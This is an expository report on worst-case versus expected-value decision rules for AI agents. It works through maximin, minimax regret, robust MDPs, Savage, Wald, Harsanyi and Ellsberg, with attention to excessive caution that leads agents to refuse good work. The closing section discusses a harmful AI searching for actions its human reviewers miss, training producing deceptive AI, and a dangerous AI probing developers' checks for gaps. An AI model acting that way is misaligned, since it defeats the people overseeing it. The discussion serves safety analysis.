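# Worst-case and average-case objectives for AI agents, and the problem of excessive caution

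## Choosing under uncertainty: the rules and a running example

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends on facts the agent does not know. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug before knowing how the patient will respond, and a delivery robot sets off before knowing which roads are clear. When no action is best in every case, the agent needs a rule for weighing good results in some cases against bad results in others. Average-case rules score an action by its average result, weighted by probability, while worst-case rules score it by its worst possible result.

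People who build AI agents have to settle this explicitly, because they must write down the objective that the agent will pursue. An agent with a worst-case objective judges actions only by how they could go wrong. Nearly every useful action could go wrong somehow, so the agent may turn down good work or do nothing at all. This is a risk even for a machine that nobody fully trusts, where a worst-case objective looks natural.

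### Actions, worlds and payoffs

The simplest decision problem has a set of actions, a set of worlds, and a payoff for each pairing of an action with a world. A world specifies every fact that affects the result; statisticians and economists call these worlds "states of nature". The payoff $u(a,w)$ is a number for how well things turn out if the agent takes action $a$ and $w$ is the true world. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, lays out this scheme for public policy and warns that the list of worlds is partly subjective, because the decision maker draws it up, and that the theory assumes the list is complete. None of the rules below, including the cautious ones, can therefore account for a possibility that nobody has thought of.

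According to Manski, decision theorists agree that an agent should never take a dominated action. An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. This rule seldom determines which action to take, and in the running example it rules out none of the three actions.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probability* | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
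| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Bold | 10 | 2 | −200 |

Wait means doing nothing, which is harmless here. Careful has a fair payoff in the two likelier worlds and a small loss in world 3. Bold has the highest payoff in world 1, which is very probably the true world, but is disastrous in world 3. Each action is best in exactly one world: Bold in world 1, Careful in world 2, and Wait in world 3.

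### The three rules

The expected-value rule picks the action with the highest average payoff, weighting each world by its probability $p(w)$:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{w} p(w)\,u(a,w)$$

Wait averages 0. Careful averages 0.90 × 6 + 0.09 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 5.75. Bold averages 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 2 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.18, so the rule picks Bold.

Averaging needs probabilities, and an agent may have none. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, credit Pierre-Simon Laplace with the "principle of insufficient reason", which treats all the worlds as equally likely when their probabilities are unknown. The source of the weights can matter as much as the decision to average. With equal weights, Careful averages 3 and Bold about −63, so the preferred choice changes to Careful.

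Maximin does without probabilities. It picks the action whose worst possible payoff is highest:

$$\max_{a} \min_{w} u(a,w)$$

The worst payoffs are 0 for Wait, −1 for Careful and −200 for Bold, so maximin picks Wait. It would still pick Wait if world 3 had a probability of one in a billion, provided world 3 stayed on the list. More generally, maximin picks inaction whenever inaction is harmless and every other action loses something in some world.

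The statistician Abraham Wald made maximin a central rule of statistics in the 1940s. He stated it in terms of losses, as the rule of making the largest loss as small as possible, which is called minimax. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, recalls that Wald gave no motivation for the rule, saying only that it might appeal to some. Mathematically, the problem is a two-player game in which nature picks the world that hurts the agent most. An agent can follow the rule without believing that nature is hostile, because the opponent is a device for finding the worst case.

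The third rule compares each payoff with what the agent could have had. Regret is the gap between the best payoff available in a given world and the payoff the agent got there. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a} \max_{w} \left[ \max_{b} u(b,w) - u(a,w) \right]$$

The best payoffs in the three worlds are 10, 4 and 0. Subtracting each action's payoffs from these gives the regrets.

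| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Bold | 0 | 2 | 200 | 200 |

Minimax regret selects Careful. It counts the 10 points that an agent gives up by choosing Wait in world 1 as a loss, whereas maximin leaves them out.

Savage is generally credited with this version, though he thought that little of it was his own and saw it foreshadowed in Wald's work. He found the word "regret" too emotional and wrote "loss" instead, so the "minimax rule" in his book is what this report calls minimax regret. He also complained that readers who confused his loss with negative income concluded that the rule was ultrapessimistic.

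The two worst-case rules are easy to confuse, and Manski separates them with a choice between two medical treatments. Suppose, for example, that treatment A cures between 40 and 50 percent of patients, treatment B cures between 30 and 90 percent, and nothing more is known. Maximin compares the lowest possible cure rates and picks A. Minimax regret compares how far each treatment could fall short of the other. A's cure rate could be as much as 50 percentage points lower than B's (40 against 90), while B's could be at most 20 points lower than A's (30 against 50), so minimax regret picks B.

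The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951) by asking which axioms, or reasonable-looking conditions on choice, each rule satisfies. No rule satisfies all of them. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which traces later axiomatic work on regret back to Milnor, notes that minimax regret fails some very basic axioms.

All these calculations assume that the agent takes one action outright. Savage, following Wald, also allows mixed acts, in which the agent chooses between actions at random. Mixing can reduce the largest regret, but it can never beat the best single action on expected value, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. An agent that took Bold with a probability of about 1.5 percent and Careful otherwise would reduce the largest regret from 4 to about 3.94. The improvement is larger for the two treatments,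 where a planner who gave B to five patients in seven and A to the rest would cut the largest regret from 20 points to about 14. The running example leaves mixing out because it gains very little in the three-action table.

### From single choices to policies

An AI agent usually faces a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957), an early paper on the model, gives the example of a factory machine that ages, produces defective items and sometimes breaks down. At each stage the operator must decide whether to keep it running, inspect it or replace parts, aiming for the lowest expected cost per item.

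Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the general definition. There is a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and each such step brings a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A further distribution settles where the process starts. The name "Markov" marks the assumption that the current state and action alone determine these chances, so that earlier history makes no difference to them. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in every situation. It may consult the whole history or only the current state, and it may pick actions at random. The usual score for a policy $\pi$ is its expected discounted return,

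$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the ways chance may fall, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The three rules apply unchanged to policies, because a whole policy can count as a single action. Savage gives the example of a poker player who could, in principle, write in a notebook before the game what to do in every situation that might arise. The player would then have only one choice to make, which notebook to follow. In the three-action table, each row then stands for a policy, each world for a possible set of transition probabilities, and each entry for an expected return.

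### Three meanings of "worst case"

Writers on AI agents use "worst case" to mean different things, and the same policy can look safe under one meaning and hopeless under another. A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much these meanings can differ. From a start state, the first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise; the second action swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always chooses the first action has an expected return of about 4.74 × $p$, or 4.26 if $p$ is 0.9.

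"Worst case" can mean the unluckiest possible run of events, even if the agent knows $p$ exactly. In the example, that run passes through the bad state every time and yields 0, however close $p$ is to 1. The second action has the same worst run, so this criterion gives both actions the same score, even if one is better. García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the worst case under "inherent uncertainty" and illustrate it with two policies from work by Heger in 1994. One policy averages a single point more than the other but scores 266 points less on its unluckiest run. The criterion is useful there because it selects the other policy, which gives up one point on average to do much better in the worst case. But García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested Heger's learning method in 2003, in a simulated world with a cliff, the method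 was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

"Worst case" can also mean the worst model in a set. The agent averages over chance outcomes but does not know their exact probabilities. If it knows only that $p$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the worst model for the first action has $p$ = 0.6, which gives an expected return of 2.84. The worst model for the second action has $p$ = 0.9, which gives 0.47, so this time the criterion selects the first action, the better one. The set of candidate models is called the uncertainty set, and a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in such a set is called a robust Markov decision process. Maximin on the three-action table is an example of this second meaning, with three worlds in the uncertainty set.

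The worst case can also be the worst probability distribution in a set, which is useful when the agent has only a rough idea of how likely each model is. Suppose $p$ is either 0.6 or 0.9, and the agent puts the probability of the lower value between 20 and 50 percent. The least favourable belief is 50 percent, which makes $p$ average 0.75 and the return 3.55. This rule is usually called maximin expected utility, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes it as a hybrid of averaging and worst-case thinking.

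In the three-action table, the hybrid rule can choose a different action from both the expected-value rule and maximin. If the probability of world 3 can lie anywhere from 0 to 5 percent, and worlds 1 and 2 share the rest in their original ratio of ten to one, Bold's lowest average is about −1.2 and Careful's is about 5.5. The hybrid rule therefore picks Careful, while the expected-value rule picks Bold and maximin picks Wait. If the set includes every possible distribution, including the one that puts all its weight on world 3, each action's lowest average is its worst payoff, and the hybrid rule becomes maximin. The degree of caution therefore depends heavily on how wide a set of distributions the designer allows.

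### Guarantees, choice rules and excessive caution

A worst-case guarantee is a proved lower bound on a policy's performance across every world in the set. Under a worst-case choice rule, the agent picks the policy with the highest such bound. A policy's guarantee doesn't depend on how it was chosen. Careful's payoff is never below −1, whether the agent chose it by minimax regret, equal weights or a coin toss. Manski urges economists to judge every decision method by its performance across all the worlds they consider possible, including the common practice of fitting a model and optimising as if the best estimate were true. A designer can check policies this way, and reject those that fail badly, without telling the agent to maximise its worst payoff.

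A guarantee can also serve as an argument for a choice. Savage imagines defending a minimax-regret choice against a challenger who has a tip that another act is better. He would reply that he can lose at most a known, small amount, and that the challenger cannot say the same of the other act. He finds this persuasive only when that amount is small compared with what he could lose with the other act, in worlds that common sense does not dismiss as nearly incredible.

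Excessive caution here means giving up value without gaining any safety worth having, and inaction is its extreme form. An agent that picks Wait over Careful gives up 5.75 points on average to avoid losing 1 point in a world with a probability of 1 percent. That caution is excessive unless the single point stands for something much worse than its size suggests. An agent that picks Careful over Bold gives up only 1.43 points on average and is spared a further loss of 199 points in world 3. If it were certain of its probabilities and payoffs, it would still judge Bold the better choice, but not by much, and that judgment depends on an estimate that is easy to get wrong. If the probability of world 3 is above roughly 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent, with worlds 1 and 2 in the same ratio as before, Careful has the higher average too.

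## The arguments for maximising expected value

In the three-action table, the expected-value rule picks Bold, which loses 200 points in world 3. Defenders of the rule have to explain why an agent should take that risk, and why it should use probabilities at all when it has little evidence for them. Some start from conditions for consistent choice, and others from the principle that an agent should never take a dominated action. A third group argues that worst-case rules don't make agents as cautious as intended, or that they lead to absurd choices in everyday life.

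### Savage's axioms

Savage derives the rule from seven axioms about preferences. He imagines an agent that can compare any two actions, including hypothetical ones that assign any result to any world. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, the agent acts as if it had a single probability distribution over the worlds and a number, called a utility, for how much it values each result. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that distribution.

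One axiom requires a consistent ranking, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Two more separate the agent's tastes from its beliefs. The first requires a better result to be better in every world, and the second requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Under the sure-thing principle, the choice between two actions depends only on the worlds where their results differ. Under the continuity axiom, an agent that prefers one action to another can divide the worlds into groups so unlikely that changing the result in any one group, even to a catastrophe, would not reverse the preference. The remaining two axioms are technical.

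*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) uses a bet to show how choices reveal probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a free choice between $100 if candidate X wins an election and $100 if X loses. Refusing both would be foolish. Taking the first implies that you give X at least an even chance of winning, and taking the second implies at most an even chance. One such choice proves little, because a person with no settled opinion could pick at random. The axioms are needed to ensure that all of an agent's choices fit the same probabilities.

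Savage introduces the sure-thing principle, in a chapter later reprinted as *The sure-thing principle*, with a businessman who is considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Maximin is consistent with this reasoning, because if buying has the higher worst payoff when the Republican wins and also when the Democrat wins, it has the higher worst payoff overall.

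Savage's axiom is stronger than the principle the story illustrates, and maximin violates it. Suppose the agent loses 200 points in world 3 whatever it does. Bold and Careful then have the same worst payoff, so maximin ranks them equally. If the agent instead gains 5 points in world 3 whatever it does, the worst payoffs are 2 for Bold and 4 for Careful, so maximin ranks Careful higher. Maximin's ranking therefore depends on the payoff in world 3, even though that payoff is the same for both actions.

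A designer can repair this by breaking ties with the second-worst payoff, then the third-worst, and so on. A payoff that both actions share then cancels out, and with a finite list of worlds the sure-thing principle holds. But both plain maximin and the repaired rule violate continuity. Under either rule, an action that yields 6 in every world beats one that yields 0 in every world, but if the 6 becomes −200 in one group of worlds, however unlikely, the choice reverses.

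Critics dispute that rational agents must obey the axioms. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the axioms require an agent to treat every uncertainty like ordinary probability, with no distinction between the chance of heads in a fair toss and the chance that Donald Trump wins re-election. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to a gamble in a pure game of chance. He holds that the analogy is convincing in some cases and that a different argument is better in others.

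Defenders often reply that an agent that violates the axioms will make sequences of choices that are sure to leave it worse off than it could have been. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz sets out this reply and questions it. Maximin expected utility, the hybrid rule that ranks options by their worst average over a set of probability distributions, can lead to such a sequence. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. A bet on it costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins, and the toss of a separate, fair coin determines whether the bet is on heads or tails.

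If the agent must answer before the fair coin lands, it will win half the time whatever the unknown bias is, for an average gain of 5 cents, so it accepts. Once it has seen the fair coin, it is betting on a particular side, which may come up only 40 percent of the time. In that worst case it loses 6 cents on average, so it refuses. An agent that decides again at this point always ends up with nothing, so it would prefer not to see the fair coin.

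The agent can avoid the loss by adopting a plan at the start and sticking to it. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a different defence. It argues that such a sequence can't show an agent's choices to be irrational if the agent cares about the uncertainty of its prospects in itself, and not just about the results. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, gives a newer version of the argument. It proves that an agent must maximise expected utility if it judges actions by their outcomes and never has reason to hand over to a successor that chooses differently. The proof requires the agent to meet this condition in every conceivable set-up, however artificial, and someone who rejects Savage's axioms could reject that requirement too.

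### The complete class theorem

Wald reached expected value from much weaker assumptions than Savage's axioms. He asked which policies are undominated, which statisticians call "admissible". His complete class theorem shows that, under certain conditions, every undominated policy either maximises expected value for some prior or is a limit of policies that do. A prior is the agent's probability distribution over the worlds before it sees any evidence.

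For a finite number of worlds and actions, Abram Demski gives a geometric proof in the essay *Complete Class* (2018). Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected payoffs in the different worlds. An agent that may choose between policies at random can also reach every point on the line between any two of them, so the set of reachable points has no dents. An undominated policy lies on the upper edge of this set, and a flat surface can touch the edge there with the whole set on one side of it. The slope of the surface gives a weight $p(w)$ for each world, and none of the weights is negative. Scaled to add up to 1, they form a prior for which the policy $\pi$ does at least as well as any rival $\pi'$:

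$$\sum_w p(w)\,V_w(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_w p(w)\,V_w(\pi'),$$

where $V_w(\pi)$ is the expected payoff of $\pi$ in world $w$.

The proof depends on letting the agent choose at random, as one of Demski's examples shows. With two possible worlds, one action gives 2 in both, another gives 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and a third gives 10 and 1. None of the three dominates another, and maximin picks the safe action, which always gives 2. But that action doesn't maximise expected value under any prior, because at least one of the other two always has an expected value of 5.5 or more. If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the two riskier actions, it gets 5.5 on average in either world, so the coin toss dominates the safe action.

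*On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem in both directions, so that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected value for some prior. But a policy that maximises expected value can still be dominated if the prior gives some worlds no weight. For example, an agent certain that it is in world 3 would be indifferent between Wait and an action that yields 0 in world 3 and −5 in the other two, although Wait dominates that action. If the prior gives every world some weight, any policy that maximises expected value is undominated.

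With infinitely many worlds, the theorem needs further conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) assumes that the set of worlds is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges), that each policy's expected loss varies continuously from world to world, and that the set of achievable losses includes its lower boundary. Without such conditions, an undominated policy may not be optimal for any single prior. For example, using the sample average to estimate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution is an undominated policy, but it is optimal only in the limit as the prior spreads ever more thinly over the whole number line.

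Later authors weakened the conditions. According to *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), Lucien Le Cam removed Wald's requirement that the set of decisions be compact and allowed losses to be infinite. In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (2019), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues assume only that losses cannot fall below some fixed level. In exchange, they allow finitely additive probabilities, which can put all their weight on numbers below one half and within any distance of it, however small, without putting weight on any single number.

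Schervish and colleagues also prove that every minimax policy maximises expected value for a least favourable prior. This is the prior that makes the agent's best achievable average as low as possible. In the finite case, with random choice allowed,

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w} V_w(\pi) \;=\; \min_{p}\max_{\pi}\sum_w p(w)\,V_w(\pi),$$

and a prior that attains the minimum on the right is least favourable. In the three-action table both sides equal 0, and certainty of world 3 is one such prior. It isn't the only one. If worlds 1 and 2 keep their original ratio of ten to one, any probability of world 3 above about 85 percent also makes Wait the best choice. An agent following maximin thus treats a 1 percent possibility as if it were at least 85 percent likely.

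Harsanyi concludes that anyone who follows maximin has in effect assigned the worst possibility a probability of one, or nearly one. That is true of the three-action table but not in general. In Demski's example, the least favourable prior gives the two worlds equal weight.

Defenders of maximin answer that nobody has to believe this prior. A designer may choose a policy for its guaranteed payoff, and the prior then only describes that choice after the fact. A commenter on *Complete Class* objected to the theorem as a whole on the same grounds, that a prior can rationalise a choice without having produced it, and Demski largely agreed. Ui (2021) warns in *Statistical Decisions and Subjective Expected Utility* that Wald's theorem and Savage's theory are quite different in content and purpose, despite their resemblance. Savage's axioms tie all of an agent's choices to a single distribution,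 while Wald's theorem shows that each undominated policy is optimal under some prior, but not which prior to use.

That makes the theorem a weak argument against maximin, since the maximin policy is normally among those it allows. Sometimes the requirement to avoid dominated policies excludes nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies a planner who must decide whether to adopt a treatment when even unlimited data would not settle its effect. Every rule is undominated in that setting, whereas if data can settle the effect, a 1956 result by Karlin and Rubin leaves only threshold rules, which adopt the treatment if the measured benefit exceeds some cut-off.

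The requirement does count against the agent that refused the bet after seeing the fair coin. Whatever the bias of the other coin, the agent's policy yields nothing and accepting yields an average of 5 cents, so the policy is dominated. An agent that applied maximin expected utility once, to whole policies, would have accepted.

### Caution in the utilities

Much of the apparent recklessness of maximising expected value comes from averaging money instead of utility. In *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that an agent should express caution in its utilities and keep the expected-value rule. He was arguing against maximin expected utility, which assumes the worst about Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty to which an agent cannot attach a definite probability) and averages over the rest.

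Soares illustrates the difference between money and utility with a thousand-sided die. One option pays $100 whatever the die shows. The other costs $898 if the die shows a 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The second option's average payoff is a tenth of a cent higher, but Soares would take the first, because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollars help. If the same numbers were utilities, he would take the second without hesitation, since the pain of losing would already be counted in the figures.

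The same reasoning explains a pattern of choices that might seem to require a special rule. Suppose one bet costs $1,000,000 and pays $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and another offers the same terms for tails. Soares would refuse either bet alone but accept both together, because together they guarantee a profit of one dollar. He can justify this without any doubt about the coin's odds, because losing a million dollars would harm him more than gaining a similar amount would help him.

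Soares then argues that maximin expected utility doesn't even make an agent cautious. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average $5) | gain $10 |

The player assigns no probabilities to the boxes but trusts the odds inside the drawers. Both drawers do worse in Box 1, where drawer A averages $3 and drawer B averages $2. Maximin expected utility therefore picks drawer A, and the player loses $1,000 in 99 percent of cases. Soares expects most people to take drawer B, with its small, certain gain. He thinks the rule makes an agent too defensive about one arbitrary part of its uncertainty and no less reckless about the rest.

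The example is a good objection to adopting the rule for protection against bad luck. It is less useful for comparing the rule with expected value, because an agent that averaged dollars would also choose drawer A if it thought box 1 was more than five-sixths likely. If the payoffs were utilities that reflected a dislike of large losses, the agent following the rule and the agent maximising expected value would both choose drawer B. An agent that used plain maximin, which looks at the worst single result instead of the worst average, would also choose drawer B.

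Soares's other main example concerns a tennis match that has already taken place. A trusted friend gives you a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player called Anabel won. You haven't worked out whether the sentence is true, so you know only that your probability that she won should be 0 or 1. A bookmaker offers you odds of a billion to one on the player of your choice. Whichever player you consider, the probability that they won is 0 in the worst case, so the rule requires you to refuse the bet.

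A defender of the rule can put more of the blame on the set of probabilities, which is as wide as possible. The refusal also depends on whether the agent can commit itself to a random choice. If it tossed a fair coin to choose which player to bet on, and committed itself to the result, it would have an even chance of winning whoever had won the match, so under the rule it would accept the bet. But if it reconsidered after the toss, it would refuse again.

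Soares accepts that an agent should play defensively when it has reason to think it faces an opponent. An expected-value agent does this automatically as the evidence comes in, whereas an agent using the hybrid rule plays defensively no matter how favourable its experience has been. He also accepts that the rule may help people as a rough guide, because people are overconfident and the outcomes of real choices are measured in money or time, not in utilities.

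Utilities cannot capture everything that defenders of worst-case rules want, however, because they apply only to results. A $10 prize is the same result whether it comes from a fair coin or from a coin of unknown bias. An agent that averages over the unknown bias and arrives at a probability of one half must value the two bets equally, although many people prefer the fair coin, just as they prefer known odds in Ellsberg's urn problems. The designer could count "losing a bet with unclear odds" as a separate, worse result, but that would build a different decision rule into the utilities.

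A designer can make an expected-value agent more cautious by increasing the penalty for a bad outcome, but the penalty needed depends on the probability that the designer doubts. In the three-action table, the loss in world 3 is 200 points. If the agent gives world 3 a probability of 1 percent, the loss has to exceed 343 points for the agent to take Careful. If the agent puts the probability at 0.1 percent, with worlds 1 and 2 in the same ratio as before, the loss has to exceed about 3,450 points.

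### Harsanyi against Rawls

The best-known criticism of maximin comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which institutions people would agree on if none of them knew their own talents or place in society. He argued that they would use maximin and would therefore judge a society by the position of its worst-off members. Harsanyi had earlier proposed a similar thought experiment in which each person assumes an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility, which favours the society with the highest average utility.

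Harsanyi's main objection is that maximin lets a tiny chance of disaster outweigh any ordinary benefit. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers: a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and an excellent job in Chicago that you can take only by flying there. The worst result of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin selects the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the other job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi attributes this problem to maximin's failure to satisfy continuity, since the choice depends on an unlikely event however small its probability.

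The example assumes, as Harsanyi states, that staying in New York carries no risk of death. Without this assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin is indifferent between them. Maximin's advice therefore depends on which remote possibilities one considers, which is arguably a worse defect than excessive caution. But plane crashes have known and very low rates, whereas Rawls rejected probabilities only where no evidence supports them. In those cases, nobody can say that disaster is unlikely.

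Harsanyi replies that any decision rule implies probabilities, and that maximin implies a near-certainty of being the worst-off person, which nothing justifies. He grants that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but only where expected utility gives much the same ones. He also objects to its moral consequences. If a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer, Rawls's principle favours the cancer patient. The drug would give that patient only a few more months.

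Rawls answered that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi thought this answer inept, since a country that allocates scarce medical staff faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also insisted that his criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty were "two very different things", and gave reasons for the first that did not rely on the second. If he is right, objections to the decision rule do not undermine his theory of justice, but the theory also gives an agent no reason to adopt the rule.

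Philosophers also still argue over Harsanyi's side of the exchange. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps his framework but replaces expected utility with a newer theory of risk, and reaches a view that gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that Buchak's position relies on a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption.

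Harsanyi himself thought maximin had a modest use as an approximation. It helps economists who study taxation because it requires less detailed information about how much each person values money. If a maximin study found that the best top rate of income tax was 50 percent, someone who cared about average utility could infer that the right rate was no higher, and perhaps a little lower.

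## The arguments for planning for the worst case

People who plan for the worst usually have harder situations in mind than Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, ones where nobody knows the probabilities, someone is trying to cause harm, a mistake would be permanent, or a method has to work in conditions its designer can't foresee. These are all reasons to want a worst-case guarantee, but it is less clear that they are reasons to give an agent a worst-case choice rule.

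### Missing and unreliable probabilities

Averages can depend heavily on small probabilities. In the three-action table, world 2 has a probability of 9 percent, and worlds 1 and 3 share the other 91 percent. If $q$ is the probability of world 3, the averages are

$$\text{Bold: } 10(0.91-q)+2(0.09)-200q = 9.28-210q$$

$$\text{Careful: } 6(0.91-q)+4(0.09)-q = 5.82-7q$$

Bold has the higher expected value only while $q$ is below about 1.7 percent. In the table $q$ is 1 percent, so moving 0.7 percentage points of probability from world 1 to world 3 is enough to make Careful the better choice. An agent would need about 800 trials before the difference between these two rates reached twice the standard error. Choosing Bold by mistake can also lose more than choosing Careful by mistake. Careful gives up 3.46 points on average if world 3 is impossible, but Bold gives up almost 17 if $q$ is 10 percent.

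A defender of averaging can reply that an agent unsure of $q$ should also average over the possible values of $q$. Both formulas are linear in $q$, so only the mean matters. An agent that thinks 0.5 percent and 3 percent are equally likely should act as if $q$ were 1.75 percent, so it will choose Careful. This deals with the fragility if the agent has some basis for the mean, but evidence too weak to support a single value of $q$ may also be too weak to support a mean.

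In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many people act as if they had no such mean. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The player chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D, on the color of one ball drawn from the urn.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
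| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. These choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since yellow pays the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Ellsberg found a similar preference with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins.

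Maximin expected utility, the hybrid rule, allows both choices. If its set of distributions includes every possible mix, the lowest chances of winning are one third for A, zero for B, one third for C and two thirds for D. A narrower set gives the same choices. An agent that considers only mixes with between 27 and 33 black balls values A at $33.33, B at $30, C at $63.33 and D at $66.67, so it would give up only about $3 to avoid the less certain bet in each pair.

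Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). In their framework, an action can give the agent a lottery with known odds in each world, so the agent can mix two actions by chance. They keep several familiar conditions, including that the agent ranks actions consistently and prefers actions that do better in every world. Their main change is to the independence axiom, which usually requires an agent that prefers one action to another to still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportions, with any third action. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same result in every world.

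They add an axiom called uncertainty aversion. If an agent is indifferent between two actions, it must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, an agent might be indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which to bet on, its chance of winning is one third however many of the balls are black, so the toss protects it against having picked the rarer colour. The usual independence axiom fails here because mixing with a bet on yellow helps a bet on black more than it helps a bet on red.

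An agent that satisfies all these axioms acts as if it had a set $C$ of distributions and solved

$$\max_a \min_{p\in C}\sum_w p(w)\,u(a,w)$$

The axioms don't determine how wide $C$ should be, so a designer who accepts them still has to decide how cautious the agent will be. $C$ can even contain a single distribution, which gives the expected-value rule. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for AI agents, uses sets of distributions in a similar way.

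In the three-action table, suppose only the split between worlds 1 and 3 is in doubt. The averages for Bold and Careful both fall as $q$ rises, so the rule uses the highest value of $q$ in the set. The agent takes Careful if that value is between 1.7 percent and about 83 percent, and Wait if it is higher. Doubt about a probability therefore gives little support to plain maximin, which picks Wait without any estimate of $q$. It gives more support to the hybrid rule, at least for people who share the preferences in Ellsberg's example. But a designer who distrusts the estimate could also reach Careful without a worst-case rule, by calculating both averages with $q$ at, say, 5 percent, where Bold's is already negative.

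The urn choices also have a less radical explanation. A commenter on Soares's *Knightian uncertainty* pointed out that whoever offers the bet on black can save money by leaving out the black balls, and whoever offers the bet on red or yellow can do the same by leaving out the yellow ones. An expected-value agent that suspected this would also choose A and D.

### Opponents

Suppose there is a probability $x$ that an opponent watches the agent choose and then picks the worst world for that choice. Otherwise the worlds keep their original probabilities. Bold averages $7.18(1-x)-200x$, and Careful averages $5.75(1-x)-x$. An expected-value agent switches from Bold to Careful once $x$ is above about 0.7 percent, and from Careful to Wait once $x$ is above about 85 percent. If it is certain of the opponent, it makes the same choice as maximin. Belief in an opponent can therefore justify worst-case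 behaviour even if the agent still maximises expected value.

But people who invoke the worst case often have no opponent in mind. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021) separates several reasons for assuming that things will go badly, and says he had been confusing two of them until shortly before he wrote it. Sometimes a process is searching for the option that will hurt you, and sometimes it picks without regard to whether it hurts you, but most of the options it could pick are bad.

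His example of real adversarial selection is a team of ten clever people checking the actions proposed by an AI that wants to cause harm. Even if harmful actions are rare, the AI will probably find one that the team overlooks, because it is looking for them. If one action in a million is disastrous, an agent that takes a thousand actions at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of taking it, while an opponent able to search all million will find it.

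Shlegeris argues that training an AI is different because the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, isn't designed to produce a dangerous one. It repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. If half of the networks it might produce are safe, there is an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous networks are among the possibilities, not just on whether one exists. Hubinger and colleagues make this kind of claim about proportions when they say that training has more routes to a deceptive AI than to a reliably well-behaved one. Once training has produced a dangerous AI, however, that AI may search for gaps in its developers' checks, and then a single gap can matter.

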